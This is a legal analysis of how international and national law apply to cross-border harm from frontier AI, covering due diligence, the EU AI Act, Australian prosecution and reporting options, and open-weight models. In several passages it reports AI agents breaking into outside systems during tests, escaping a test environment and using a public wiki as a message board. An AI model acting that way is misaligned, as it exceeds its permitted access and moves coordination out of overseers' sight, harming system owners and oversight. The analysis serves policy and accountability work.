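The human rights argument does not depend on extending a rule about pollution to software, but it is limited by jurisdiction. States owe human rights obligations to people within their jurisdiction, which usually means people on their territory or under their control. A patient in Sydney does not clearly come within US jurisdiction just because an American model disrupted her hospital, so the argument is weakest for ordinary damage across a border. It is strongest for extinction, the least certain harm, because the threat would reach Americans too, and the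 United States must protect them whatever it owes to Australians.

Treaty coverage is also uneven. The United States has ratified the main treaty, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, but has long maintained that it does not apply outside US territory. China has signed the covenant but has not ratified it.

For ordinary harms, an analysis in Just Security makes the more cautious claim that international law "arguably" requires states to exercise care when they allow companies to develop and deploy AI agents on their territory, whether the harm comes from malfunction or misuse. The caution is justified because lawyers and governments disagree about its first premise.

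### Binding duty or voluntary norm

The UN norm on territory closely resembles the *Corfu Channel* principle, yet states labelled it voluntary. Coco and de Souza Dias argue that the label matters less than it seems. In their view, existing international law applies to computers as it does to everything else unless states have agreed on an exception. They find a "patchwork" of four sets of duties that already require care online:

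- the *Corfu Channel* principle, which concerns violations of other states' rights,
- the no-harm rule, which concerns significant cross-border harm even from lawful activities,
- the duty to protect human rights, and
- duties under the law of armed conflict.

Two years later, Kenny (2023) rejected this approach in *Cyber Operations and the Status of Due Diligence Obligations in International Law*. Kenny argues that due diligence is only a standard of care attached to some other rule, which a claimant must identify first. In *Corfu Channel* that rule was the right of ships to innocent passage, and in *Pulp Mills* it was a river treaty together with environmental custom. The Court warned in the Srebrenica case that it was not laying down a general law of prevention. Kenny adds that no state is known to have acted against a cyber operation because it believed the law required it to, and that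 many states break into foreign systems themselves. If a general duty of care existed, states would not have needed to negotiate separate rules for one field after another.

Kenny reads *Corfu Channel* more narrowly than the judgment supports. The Court stated the obligation concerning territory in general terms and listed it separately from the freedom of navigation. Coco and de Souza Dias agree with Kenny that due diligence needs an underlying rule, so the dispute is over whether the no-harm rule extends beyond the environment. They note that the *Trail Smelter* tribunal drew on precedents about weapons and the treatment of foreigners, and that the Commission's articles protect people and property as well as nature. These are good arguments for a broad rule, but they do not establish that states accept one for computer networks.

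Governments disagree on whether the duty is binding. CCDCOE's *Due diligence*, an entry in an online legal reference work from a NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre, lists twelve states that treat it as binding, including Australia, France, Germany and Japan, and says Israel, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and Canada treat it as a voluntary norm. In 2023, Kenny described the supporters as mostly European, but the African Union has since declared the duty binding, which greatly increases their number.

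The United States, the state that matters most for frontier AI, is still not among the supporters. It has said that it has not identified the state practice and legal conviction needed for a general duty. China declared in 2021 that no state "shall" knowingly allow its territory to be used for cyber activities that undermine national security or interests, but this wording could describe either existing law or a rule that China would like. Of the three home states, only France clearly accepts a binding duty. If a customary rule forms, the United States could claim exemption as a persistent objector.

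The premise is stronger for physical harms than for purely digital ones. If a model helped someone make a pathogen that spread abroad, an affected state could rely on the no-harm rule without mentioning cyberspace, because the damage would be physical. The home state would reply that the danger came from a criminal's use of the model and not from the physical effects of training it. No court has decided the point. Kenny's objections apply in full to a purely digital intrusion, and a claim against the United States over one would probably fail at the first premise.

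The voluntary norm could still have legal effects. According to the climate opinion, non-binding standards can help determine what due diligence requires, so a court that found a binding duty could use the UN norms to help define it.

### What the state must know

In *Corfu Channel*, the Court said that a state's control over its territory does not prove that it knew, or should have known, what happened there. Governments have since taken different positions on how much knowledge triggers the duty, as statements collected by CCDCOE and Kenny show.

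| Government | Status of the duty | Knowledge required | Kind of act or harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| African Union (2024) | Binding | Knew or should have known | Internationally wrongful act |
| Australia (2020) | Binding, according to CCDCOE | Is aware | Internationally wrongful act |
| Austria (2024) | Binding | Knows or should know | Activity contrary to another state's rights |
| Canada (2022) | Voluntary, according to CCDCOE | Has knowledge | Significant harmful effects on another state's legal rights |
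| Czech Republic (2024) | Binding | Is or should reasonably be aware | Serious adverse consequences |
| New Zealand (2020) | Not settled | Actual knowledge only | Malicious cyber activity |

If a state has to act only on risks it actually knows about, its government benefits from not finding out. This is a particular problem with frontier AI, because the developer runs most of the tests and a government can remain ignorant by not asking for the results. A "should have known" test is stricter, but how much stricter depends on whether the state has to look for information about risks. Coco and de Souza Dias think that the *Corfu Channel* principle requires a state only to have enough public capacity to learn of threats, while the no-harm rule also requires it to keep up with technological change. The climate opinion goes further and requires states to seek the scientific information they need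 to assess a risk. If that duty applied to AI, a government could not defend itself by saying that it had never asked.

International lawyers also disagree about what a state must know before the duty applies. The Tallinn Manual's experts thought the duty covered only operations that were under way or imminent. Coco and de Souza Dias argue that a serious risk is enough, even if the operation is still remote.

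The difference would be decisive for an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Suppose a developer plans to publish a model that can break into hospital networks. The home state has no operation to stop before publication, and afterwards it can't recall the copies that criminals abroad have downloaded. Under Australia's 2020 position, the duty applies when a state is aware of a wrongful act and able to end it, so the home state might never have a duty to act. A duty to prevent foreseeable harm would require it to act before publication.

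Lawyers also disagree about when a careless state breaches its obligations. Coco and de Souza Dias hold that a state breaches the *Corfu Channel* principle only when the harmful act occurs, and the no-harm rule only when it fails to compensate for the damage. Under the climate opinion, the breach seems to occur earlier, when the state fails to regulate. The Court wrote that responsibility does not depend on proof of damage, although a claim for compensation does. On either view, the state's duty to take care begins when the risk arises.

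### How likely and how grave

The law sets no minimum probability of harm. Under the Commission's articles, risk depends on an accident's probability and size combined, which covers both a high chance of significant harm and a low chance of disaster. The Court also held that the required care increases with the probability and seriousness of the harm. A 1-in-1,000 chance each year of an epidemic that kills a million people amounts to 1,000 expected deaths a year, a risk few governments would ignore from a chemical plant. Courts do not calculate expected deaths, but the example illustrates why a low probability is not in itself a defence.

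The third premise is now easy to defend for cyber attacks, because OpenAI's agents have broken into outside systems during tests. The gravity of an attack depends on its target, which could range from a statistics website to a power grid.

The evidence for biological weapons is weaker, but the possible harm is much greater. The Court adopted an earlier tribunal's view that a state fails in due diligence if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks". When a developer adds safeguards because it can't rule out that its model would give dangerous help, that seems to be such an indication.

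Extinction from AI is the hardest case. The Court called the standard of care for the climate "stringent" because the risk was "indisputably established", and it could cite decades of assessments by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Researchers have reached no comparable agreement about extinction from AI. Without an agreed probability, the result of the combined-effect formula depends on the estimate one starts with.

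Druzin and colleagues would reply that precaution exists for exactly this situation. They are right that uncertainty doesn't excuse doing nothing, but precaution can also do harm. A model's hacking skill also helps defenders, so delaying its release may leave hospitals exposed to attackers who already have good tools. The usual formulation of the principle, in the 1992 Rio Declaration, refers to "cost-effective measures". It therefore gives more support to independent testing, secure containment and incident reporting than to a general halt. Those measures cost little relative to the possible harm, whereas a halt would be very expensive and its benefit depends on the disputed probability.

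The argument that holds even when experts disagree is therefore weaker than many advocates of regulation want. It obliges a home state only to investigate a plausible risk and take proportionate precautions. When Druzin and colleagues wrote, California's governor had vetoed a bill on catastrophic AI risks, but California and New York have since passed laws on frontier models. So the United States could argue that it has begun to meet this obligation, though a court would have to judge whether the laws were adequate.

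### The means to act

The fourth premise causes the least difficulty. Under the climate opinion, states with more resources must do more, and the home states of frontier developers are among the richest and best equipped. The directive that led Anthropic to disable two models in June 2026 also showed that the US government can intervene quickly when it wants to.

The Court found that a state keeps its duty to prevent harm from emissions even when many other states contribute to that harm. A home state might make a similar argument about AI, that restraining its own developers would achieve nothing because foreign rivals would build the same models. The Court's reasoning answers this argument less fully, because a single AI developer elsewhere could create the danger on its own. But a state with most of the world's frontier developers can hardly claim that its rules would make no difference.

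### Before and after the warning

The Medicare intrusion took place on 18 June 2026, before OpenAI's intrusion into Hugging Face became public in July. This timing greatly weakens any claim that the United States should have prevented the Medicare intrusion. In June, officials could have known that frontier models were skilled at hacking, but they had much less reason to expect an agent researching medicine spending to break into a foreign government's website. Public accounts do not include the date when the US government learned of the Medicare intrusion, and private warnings from developers could change this assessment.

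The risk was foreseeable after July, so a diligent home state might have asked its developers to contain their tests better and search their records for similar incidents. OpenAI began such a search after the Hugging Face incident and found the Medicare intrusion through it in August, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. ITPro reported that by late September OpenAI had disclosed six other instances of misbehaviour by its agents.

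Australia's best complaint against the United States would concern the 30 days between OpenAI's discovery and its notice. If American law had required developers to report such incidents promptly to a public authority, the United States could have alerted Australia in August. Austria considers that due diligence requires a state, at a minimum, to inform the injured state of harmful activity it knows or should know about. The United States would answer that it did not know about the activity. Australia could reply that the United States was careless to have no reporting system after July. That argument would be reasonable under the climate opinion's approach, but not under Australia's own 2020 position, which requires awareness.

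The seriousness of the harm would be another obstacle. Australia had to pay for a forensic investigation and decided to move the portal's data to a newer system, so the effects were more than detectable. But Australia found no access to sensitive personal data, so the Czech Republic's threshold of serious adverse consequences would exclude the case. The Cyprus Mail reported that Australia's own systems had failed to detect the intrusion, which makes it harder to blame the United States for not noticing it.

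If an American developer's agent did the same thing to a hospital's live systems in December 2026, the knowledge and gravity requirements would be much easier to meet, because the United States would have had five months of public warning and patients might have been harmed. Australia would still have to show that the duty was binding and find a court that could hear the case.

### Who could bring a claim

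The injured state is normally the one to bring a claim, and if several states suffer harm, each may claim separately. On climate change, the Court went further and held that states owe their climate duties to the international community as a whole, because all states share an interest in common goods such as the atmosphere and the high seas. Every state therefore has a legal interest in compliance. The same reasoning might apply to an AI catastrophe that would reach every country, but it would hardly apply to an intrusion into one country's health portal.

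The International Court of Justice hears disputes only between states that have consented to its jurisdiction. A state can give general consent, which covers disputes with any other state that has done the same, or it can consent through a clause in a treaty or for a single dispute. Australia has given general consent, but none of the three home states of frontier developers has it in place. France withdrew its general consent in 1974, during a case about its nuclear tests, and the United States withdrew its own in 1985, during a case brought by Nicaragua. The People's Republic of China has never given it. A treaty clause covers only disputes about that treaty, and no treaty with such a clause requires states to supervise AI developers.

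The classic cases reached a tribunal because the defendant state had consented in some form. Canada agreed to arbitrate over the smelter, and Uruguay had accepted the Court's jurisdiction in its river treaty with Argentina. Albania accepted jurisdiction by letter but did not pay the compensation until the 1990s. A state that wins can ask the UN Security Council to enforce the judgment, but the United States, China and France can each veto such a measure. In 1986, the United States vetoed a resolution calling on it to comply with the *Nicaragua* judgment.

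Other legal routes are limited. People within France's jurisdiction could take a right-to-life claim to the European Court of Human Rights, which in 2024 ruled against Switzerland over its climate policy. The United States and China are outside that court's jurisdiction and have not accepted individual complaints to the UN committee that monitors the Covenant. State immunity would usually prevent an Australian court from hearing a claim that the United States had regulated too little.

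An injured state could also take countermeasures without going to court. But the countermeasures would be unlawful if the duty turned out not to be binding, and Kenny notes the concern that they could escalate disputes while states disagree about the rules. Few governments would take these risks with a close ally over a minor intrusion.

The General Assembly could ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion on what states must do about dangerous AI development on their territory, as it did for greenhouse gases. This would not require the home state's consent. The opinion would not bind the United States or award Australia anything, but it could settle whether the duty to prevent harm extends beyond the environment.

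## Jurisdiction: how far national law reaches

An affected state that cannot hold the home state responsible can still try to apply its own law to the company. Jurisdiction is a state's power to make rules, judge cases and enforce decisions. These powers are separate, and a state often has the power to make rules for a foreign company without the power to enforce decisions against it.

### Rules, courts and enforcement

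Of a state's legal powers, the power to make rules extends furthest. A state may regulate what happens on its territory and what its own nationals, including its companies, do anywhere in the world. Most states also claim the power to regulate acts abroad that cause harm at home. In *Lotus* (1927), a case about a collision at sea, the Permanent Court of International Justice left states wide freedom to apply their laws to events outside their territory. But it held that a state may not exercise its power inside another state's territory without permission.

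The power to judge is the authority of a state's courts to hear a case. Courts generally look for a connection between the country and either the defendant or the harm. A civil court can often rule against a foreign company that fails to appear, provided the company was properly notified.

Enforcement covers arrests, searches, seizures and the collection of fines, and it usually stops at the border. To enforce its law abroad, a state needs another government or its courts to extradite suspects, help with evidence or recognise judgments. Courts are more willing to help a private creditor than a foreign regulator. Most American states have statutes for recognising foreign money judgments, but these exclude fines and penalties.

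Suppose a company based in the United States trains a model at a data centre in Norway and runs it for customers on servers in Singapore. A customer in Brazil uses it to hack into Brazilian hospitals.

| State | Rules it could make | Cases its courts could hear | What it could enforce alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway (training) | Safety rules for training runs | Breaches at the data centre | Closing the data centre, which helps only before training ends |
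| United States (company) | Rules for the company's conduct anywhere | Nearly any claim against the company | Fines, and orders to change or withdraw the model worldwide |
| Singapore (servers) | Rules for services run from its territory | Breaches by the service | Disconnecting the servers, until the company moves the service |
| Brazil (user and victims) | Bans on misuse, and duties for companies with Brazilian customers | The user's trial and the hospitals' claims | Arresting the user, blocking the service and seizing local assets |

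All four states can make rules, but Brazil, which suffered the harm, has little power over the company. If a Brazilian court awards the hospitals $50 million and the company has only $2 million in Brazil, the hospitals must ask an American court to help collect the other $48 million. If a Brazilian regulator instead fines the company $50 million, an American court will probably refuse to collect the fine. Brazil's best remaining leverage is that the company wants to keep its Brazilian customers. A state or bloc with a large market has more of this leverage.

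### The EU AI Act

The European Union has made the strongest attempt to bind foreign developers, by setting conditions on access to its market of about 450 million people. Its AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, no matter where the company is based, trained the model or keeps its servers. A company places a model on the market when it first makes the model available there in the course of business, whether or not it charges for it. A developer based outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it.

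Every such developer must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm. These include biological incidents, cyber offence and loss of control, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Act calls these risks "systemic" and presumes that a model poses them once its training has used more than 10^25 operations. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would pass that threshold in under 12 days. A developer whose model passes it may argue that the model is an exception. Otherwise, the developer must test the model, reduce the risks, secure the model against theft and report serious incidents without undue delay.

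A voluntary code of practice adds detail to the AI Act's requirements. CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* explains that signatories must finish a full assessment of systemic risks two weeks before they place a model on the market, and may go ahead only if they find the risk acceptable. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories, while Meta has not signed. Meta must still meet the Act's requirements and show in some other way that it does.

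The duties began to apply in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments, has postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but not enforcement against developers of general-purpose models.

The Commission can now demand documents, test a model itself or have others test it, and order a developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model. According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), a "structured dialogue" normally comes before such an order, and the Commission can make any commitments the developer offers there binding. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €30 billion could therefore be fined €900 million, whereas the maximum under California's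 transparency law is $1 million per violation. The Commission can also fine a developer for giving misleading answers or refusing access to its model.

The Commission used the first of these powers within a month, when it sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the requests to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. One set of requests concerned safety and security, and the other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The Commission has not named the recipients, but its executive vice-president, Henna Virkkunen, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models.

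On 11 September, after several incidents with OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman told developers to "get their house in order" and mentioned the power to recall models. No reported fine or recall has followed. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), so the Commission will probably have to choose its cases carefully.

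The Act at least gave OpenAI a duty under European law to report serious incidents, and an authority to report them to. OpenAI confirmed on 5 September that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board, and two days later the Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report. Cornelißen notes that the Commission would not say when the report arrived. OpenAI's leadership had reportedly known for weeks, so the company may have reported late. Australia had no such reporting rule when OpenAI emailed its notice about the Medicare portal to a public inbox.

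### Models that stay inside the company

The Act's duties depend on the EU market, so they fit poorly with models that a developer keeps to itself. The Act's preamble excludes models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer could use its strongest model for months to write code and run experiments before it had to give the Commission a risk assessment for that model. During that time, thieves could steal the model, or it could escape from a test environment.

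Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 raised a similar question. The company gave the model to selected technology and security firms so they could fix software flaws. CMS doubts that the EU had authority over the model then. The Act also covers AI systems whose output is used in the EU, but it is unclear whether this includes an attack on European computers by a model that Europeans can't buy, since "used" more naturally describes a customer relying on the output than the victim of an attack.

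The Act's exemption for research and testing before release does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which matters for autonomous agents. Suppose an unreleased American agent breaks into the computer network of a hospital in Lyon while looking for the answer to a test question. The developer would say it was doing research. The Commission could answer that an agent on the open internet is in real-world conditions, whatever the developer was trying to measure. The Commission's argument would be stronger if the developer gave the agent internet access on purpose than if the agent escaped from a closed environment, as happened before the attack on Hugging Face. No court has yet decided where exempt testing ends and real-world testing begins.

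### Complying everywhere or leaving Europe out

The EU hopes that its rules will also shape what companies do elsewhere. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this kind of influence the Brussels effect. Companies follow the strictest large market's rules worldwide when making a separate product for that market would cost more. Some of the Act's duties fit this account well. If a developer tests a model's hacking skill before releasing it in Europe, the results apply to customers everywhere. Securing the model's parameters against theft also protects every market.

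But a developer can easily separate its markets when it decides where to sell. In 2024 Meta withheld from the EU a version of its Llama models that handled images as well as text, and Apple delayed new AI features for European iPhone users. Both blamed European regulation, but not mainly the AI Act. Blocking users by location is also easier than the nationality check that led Anthropic to switch off two models for everyone in June 2026.

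A developer that earns a large share of its revenue in Europe would probably not leave to avoid paperwork. But it might hold back its newest model and sell Europeans an older one if answering the Commission's questions could delay the release for months. This would satisfy the law but give Europe limited protection. A criminal in another country could still use the new model against a European hospital, while the hospital's security staff would not have access to it.

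The evidence for a Brussels effect on the safety of frontier models is therefore weak. Several developers had published safety policies before the Act's duties applied, so their compliance does not show that the EU changed their behaviour. The risk of retaliation may also deter the Commission from restricting an American model, even if it has the legal power to do so. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price", Soares reported.

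### Could Australia prosecute OpenAI?

Australia had no AI-specific law to apply when OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare statistics portal. Its best chance of a prosecution was under ordinary computer crime law, and some experts urged it to try. In Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack*, Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, argued that the company's officers should be held to account.

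The *Cybercrime Act 2001* added the computer offences to Australia's Criminal Code and extended their geographical reach, so they can cover conduct abroad that has a result in Australia. Distance is therefore not the main obstacle. Under the same Act, a person causes unauthorised access if their conduct "substantially contributes" to it. OpenAI ran the agent and set its task, so a prosecutor could probably prove that the company's conduct meets this test.

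Intent is much harder to prove. The closest offence here is unauthorised access to restricted data, which a person must commit knowingly and intentionally, according to a summary in the Parliament of Australia's *Hackers, Fraudsters and Botnets*. Legislators had in mind a human intruder who chooses a target and knows they have no permission to enter. An AI agent cannot have a guilty intention in law, so the prosecutor must prove that the company had one. Blaine Hattie, a lawyer interviewed by Information Age, called agents "a poor fit" for such offences.

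Australian law has rules for attributing intention to a company. According to *12.3 Fault elements other than negligence*, a guide to the Criminal Code from the Attorney-General's Department, a company has the necessary intention if it "expressly, tacitly or impliedly authorised or permitted" the offence. A prosecutor can prove this from the conduct of the board or a senior manager. They can also prove it by showing that the company's culture encouraged or tolerated the offence, or that the company failed to maintain a culture that required compliance with the law.

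The provisions on culture would give Australia its most promising argument. OpenAI ran the agent without its usual safeguards, and Cornelißen reports that researchers have since revealed that OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems, a service that distributes software code, in May. If managers knew about that attack before the Medicare test in June and changed nothing, a prosecutor could argue that they tolerated break-ins. OpenAI would reply that accepting a risk of misbehaviour is different from permitting a crime. A court might well agree, because the offence requires intention and knowledge, and carelessness is not enough.

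A court is unlikely to decide the point over the Medicare breach. The federal police had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened an investigation, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. This doesn't establish that OpenAI broke no law, though The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI* reported an early view among government sources that a breach of the law was unlikely.

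The home state would have similar trouble. The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* reports that Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, thought a US criminal case over the Hugging Face intrusion was unlikely to succeed, because a conviction would require OpenAI to have been at least reckless. Gabriel Weil, also a law professor, observed in the same article that OpenAI would be liable if a human employee had broken in. The company's liability therefore depends on whether it gives the work to a person or an AI agent, even if the damage is the same.

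### Could Australia sue?

A civil claim for negligence would not require proof of intent, but Australia would have to prove that OpenAI owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions and thereby caused a kind of damage that the law compensates. It could point to simple precautions, such as limiting which websites the agent could visit, watching the run and checking the logs soon afterwards.

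The main dispute about the precautions would be whether the intrusion was foreseeable. OpenAI and the United States could each plausibly argue that it came before July's public warning. Calo thinks later defendants will find this argument harder to make now that such incidents have begun to happen.

Damages would also be difficult to recover. Australia paid for an investigation, but the agent injured nobody and broke no equipment, and courts are cautious about awarding compensation for purely financial loss. A newer Australian law lets individuals sue over serious invasions of privacy, but they would need evidence of recklessness inside the AI company, which Sparke Helmore's *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access* describes as hard to obtain. In any case, the government found no access to sensitive personal data.

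A civil judgment would be easier to enforce than a criminal one. An Australian court could hear a claim over damage in Australia, and an American court might recognise an award of compensation. The American court would probably not collect a criminal fine, and companies cannot be extradited. But OpenAI has business in Australia, which gives it good commercial reasons to cooperate regardless of what a court could make it do. TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI* (2026) reports that when the government revealed the intrusion, OpenAI and Anthropic had partnerships with planned data centres that were awaiting official clearance.

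Some scholars would go further and make developers strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of intent or carelessness. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, proposes strict liability offences for developers that cause public harm or systemic risks. He wants to close what philosophers call a responsibility gap, in which a machine causes harm that nobody predicted or controlled, so nobody answers for it. Strict liability would help victims, who rarely have access to the developer's records, and it would place responsibility on the party best able to prevent the harm. But it would also punish careful developers for accidents they could not have avoided, and it might discourage developers from disclosing incidents, which governments sometimes rely on them to do, as Australia did when it learned who had entered its portal only because OpenAI told it.

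### Australia's plan for mandatory reports

On 10 November 2026 the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had ordered after the intrusion. It plans to require developers to report misbehaving agents and cyber incidents, secure their models and allow independent evaluation. A new regulator would be able to impose penalties. The government intends to introduce a bill in 2027.

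The reporting duty has the least opposition. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament in October that they would welcome one, and acknowledged that notification was at their own discretion, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. ASPI's *Cyber & Tech Digest* (2026) described an earlier version of the plan, under which companies would have reported both to the affected organisation and to the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber security agency. Reporting to both would be a large improvement on using a public inbox.

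The reporting deadline has not been settled. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* described the duty as immediate, while TimesLIVE had pointed to Australia's existing 72-hour rule for companies that suffer an intrusion as a possible model. If a 72-hour period had begun when OpenAI discovered the Medicare intrusion on 11 August, Australia would have known by 14 August instead of 10 September. The rule would not have shortened the 54 days before the discovery, so it would work best alongside a duty to monitor agents and review their logs promptly.

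The review also suggested a new offence of failing to prevent harm, which would remove the need to prove intent. According to Information Age, a company would be guilty if it developed a model that engaged in harmful conduct and did not take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Australia already has a similar offence for companies whose employees or agents bribe foreign officials. The government has so far agreed only to consider the AI version, and its effect would depend heavily on what counts as reasonable steps. HeadTopics said companies that report in time can expect some protection from penalties, which should reduce the temptation to stay silent.

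Ministers said the duties would apply to all frontier developers "that wish to operate in Australia", according to iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*. This leaves a gap like the one in the EU's Act, because an agent can break into an Australian server even if its developer has no customers or staff there. Parliament could give the new offence the same geographical reach as existing computer crimes, but Australia would still need other countries' help to punish a developer with no assets or business there.

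The government is also encouraging companies to train models in Australia, partly because it believes this would give it greater "access and influence". Australia would then have a data centre that its inspectors could enter and assets that its courts could seize. But developers want looser copyright rules in return, and the government has refused.

### Open-weight models

National law has the least control over open-weight models. Even if the Commission ordered a developer to take down a model's files, the downloaded copies would remain in use. Users can also retrain a model to remove its safeguards, and the developer can't see what they do with it. Australians for AI Safety, a campaign group, published a survey of experts in August 2025. *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025) reports that 86% of those surveyed considered existing Australian measures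 against open-weight misuse inadequate, the highest figure it gives for any threat.

An open-weight model has no single operator. longform.social cites a count of more than 100,000 models derived from the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen family. The American company Anysphere built Composer 2, the model in its Cursor coding tool, on Kimi K2.5 from the Beijing developer Moonshot AI. Anysphere disclosed this only after the release, according to *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* (Jones, 2026). If a customer used such a model to attack a hospital, investigators might have to deal with the original developer, the company that adapted the model, the company running the servers and the customer, possibly in four countries.

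The EU's AI Act exempts open-weight models from some of its paperwork unless they pose systemic risk. Under Commission guidelines from 2025, a company that adapts a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. This spares thousands of small firms from those duties, but it leaves most of the responsibility with the original developer, which may have no office or money in Europe.

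The United States is usually the home state in disputes over AI, but it is an importer of Chinese open-weight models. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairmen of two House of Representatives committees, on homeland security and on China, published a report on American companies' use of these models. In August, 60% of American traffic through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, notes that this figure omits models that companies run on their own computers. OpenRouter's customers may also not be typical, so the figure is good evidence of widespread use but a poor estimate of the national share.

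The chairmen want to ban Chinese models from federal systems and contract work and remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Both measures are directed at organisations within American jurisdiction, not at the Chinese developers. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said in Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens* that a general ban could conflict with the constitutional protection of free speech, since the models are freely available online. He favoured rules for government suppliers. Such rules will not affect a criminal who has downloaded a copy, but they can change what established businesses do. Anysphere has told the committees that it will explore phasing out Chinese models.

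Uren finds the chairmen's account of the security risk "a bit handwavy", because any AI system, wherever it comes from, could have flaws that ordinary tests might miss. When the committees questioned DoorDash, a delivery company, it said that it treats the models' outputs as untrusted and checks the files before use. The chairmen's argument about economic dependence is stronger, since American models can cost up to 30 times as much per unit of text when companies pay for access online. They therefore also propose a national programme to build American open-weight models, which is the recommendation Uren likes best.

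Open-weight models have advantages besides price. The House Committee on Homeland Security published a July letter to DoorDash in which the chairmen accepted that companies value customisation and an alternative to a few proprietary suppliers. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending patient records to a foreign company. No foreign government can switch the model off, which is a considerable advantage for states without their own frontier developer. Outside researchers can also study the model directly without the developer's permission.

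These benefits are large for models of modest capability, and publishing such models is fairly safe. The balance changes if a model can break into well-defended networks or give serious help with a biological weapon, because the developer cannot correct a mistake after release. When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, CMS reported fears that open-weight models could match its hacking skills within six months. Restricting the leading closed models may therefore give defenders only months to repair their software.

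A state that wants to control a dangerous open-weight model has to act before publication. The EU can require a risk assessment as a condition of release in Europe, but a Chinese developer could publish on a Chinese platform, where Europeans could still find the files. Only a state with enforcement power over the developer or its computers can reliably stop publication, and it would first have to learn what the model can do.

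## Regulatory capacity: what governments can know about a model

A government that wants to stop the release of a dangerous model first has to know which model is dangerous. Regulatory capacity is its ability to work this out in time to act. The government needs information about the model, staff who can interpret that information, and an assessment that finishes before the model is widely used or replaced by a newer one.

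A government's capacity to assess a model is separate from its legal power over it. A law might let a minister ban any model that could shut down a power grid, but the minister has no grounds for a ban unless somebody has tested the model on something like a grid, and the only people who have done so may work for the developer. The UK AI Security Institute is in the opposite position. Its staff can measure how well a model attacks a network, but no statute lets them demand access to a model or block one.

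### Training

A developer training a model knows how much compute and what data it is using, can test unfinished versions, and can forecast fairly well how the model's average error in predicting text will fall. But even the developer cannot forecast nearly as well which practical skills the model will gain as that error falls.

Governments see very little of a model while it is being trained. The EU's AI Act requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model passing the Act's compute threshold. California's main law on frontier models, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), covers a company from the moment it starts a training run above the law's compute threshold. But the six main duties listed in National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) do not include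 telling the state about the run. In August 2026, OpenAI itself asked California to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation, according to Chen's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (2026).

### Use inside the company

SB 53 gives California limited information about the period when only the developer uses a new model. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* explains that the developer must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. An earlier version of the bill would have made these assessments public. Amendments replaced publication with confidential summaries, according to a bill analysis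 by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

Governments learn little from mandatory summaries of a company's assessments if the assessments themselves are poor. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, warn that companies have a reason to do fewer or less rigorous assessments if the law sets no minimum for them. They also point out that some state laws restrict officials from sharing what they learn about internal use, even though the federal government is better placed to act on a threat to national security.

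The most detailed outside account of internal use came from METR, a Berkeley non-profit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models and let its researchers interview staff. The researchers concluded that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), they agreed with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated AI research.

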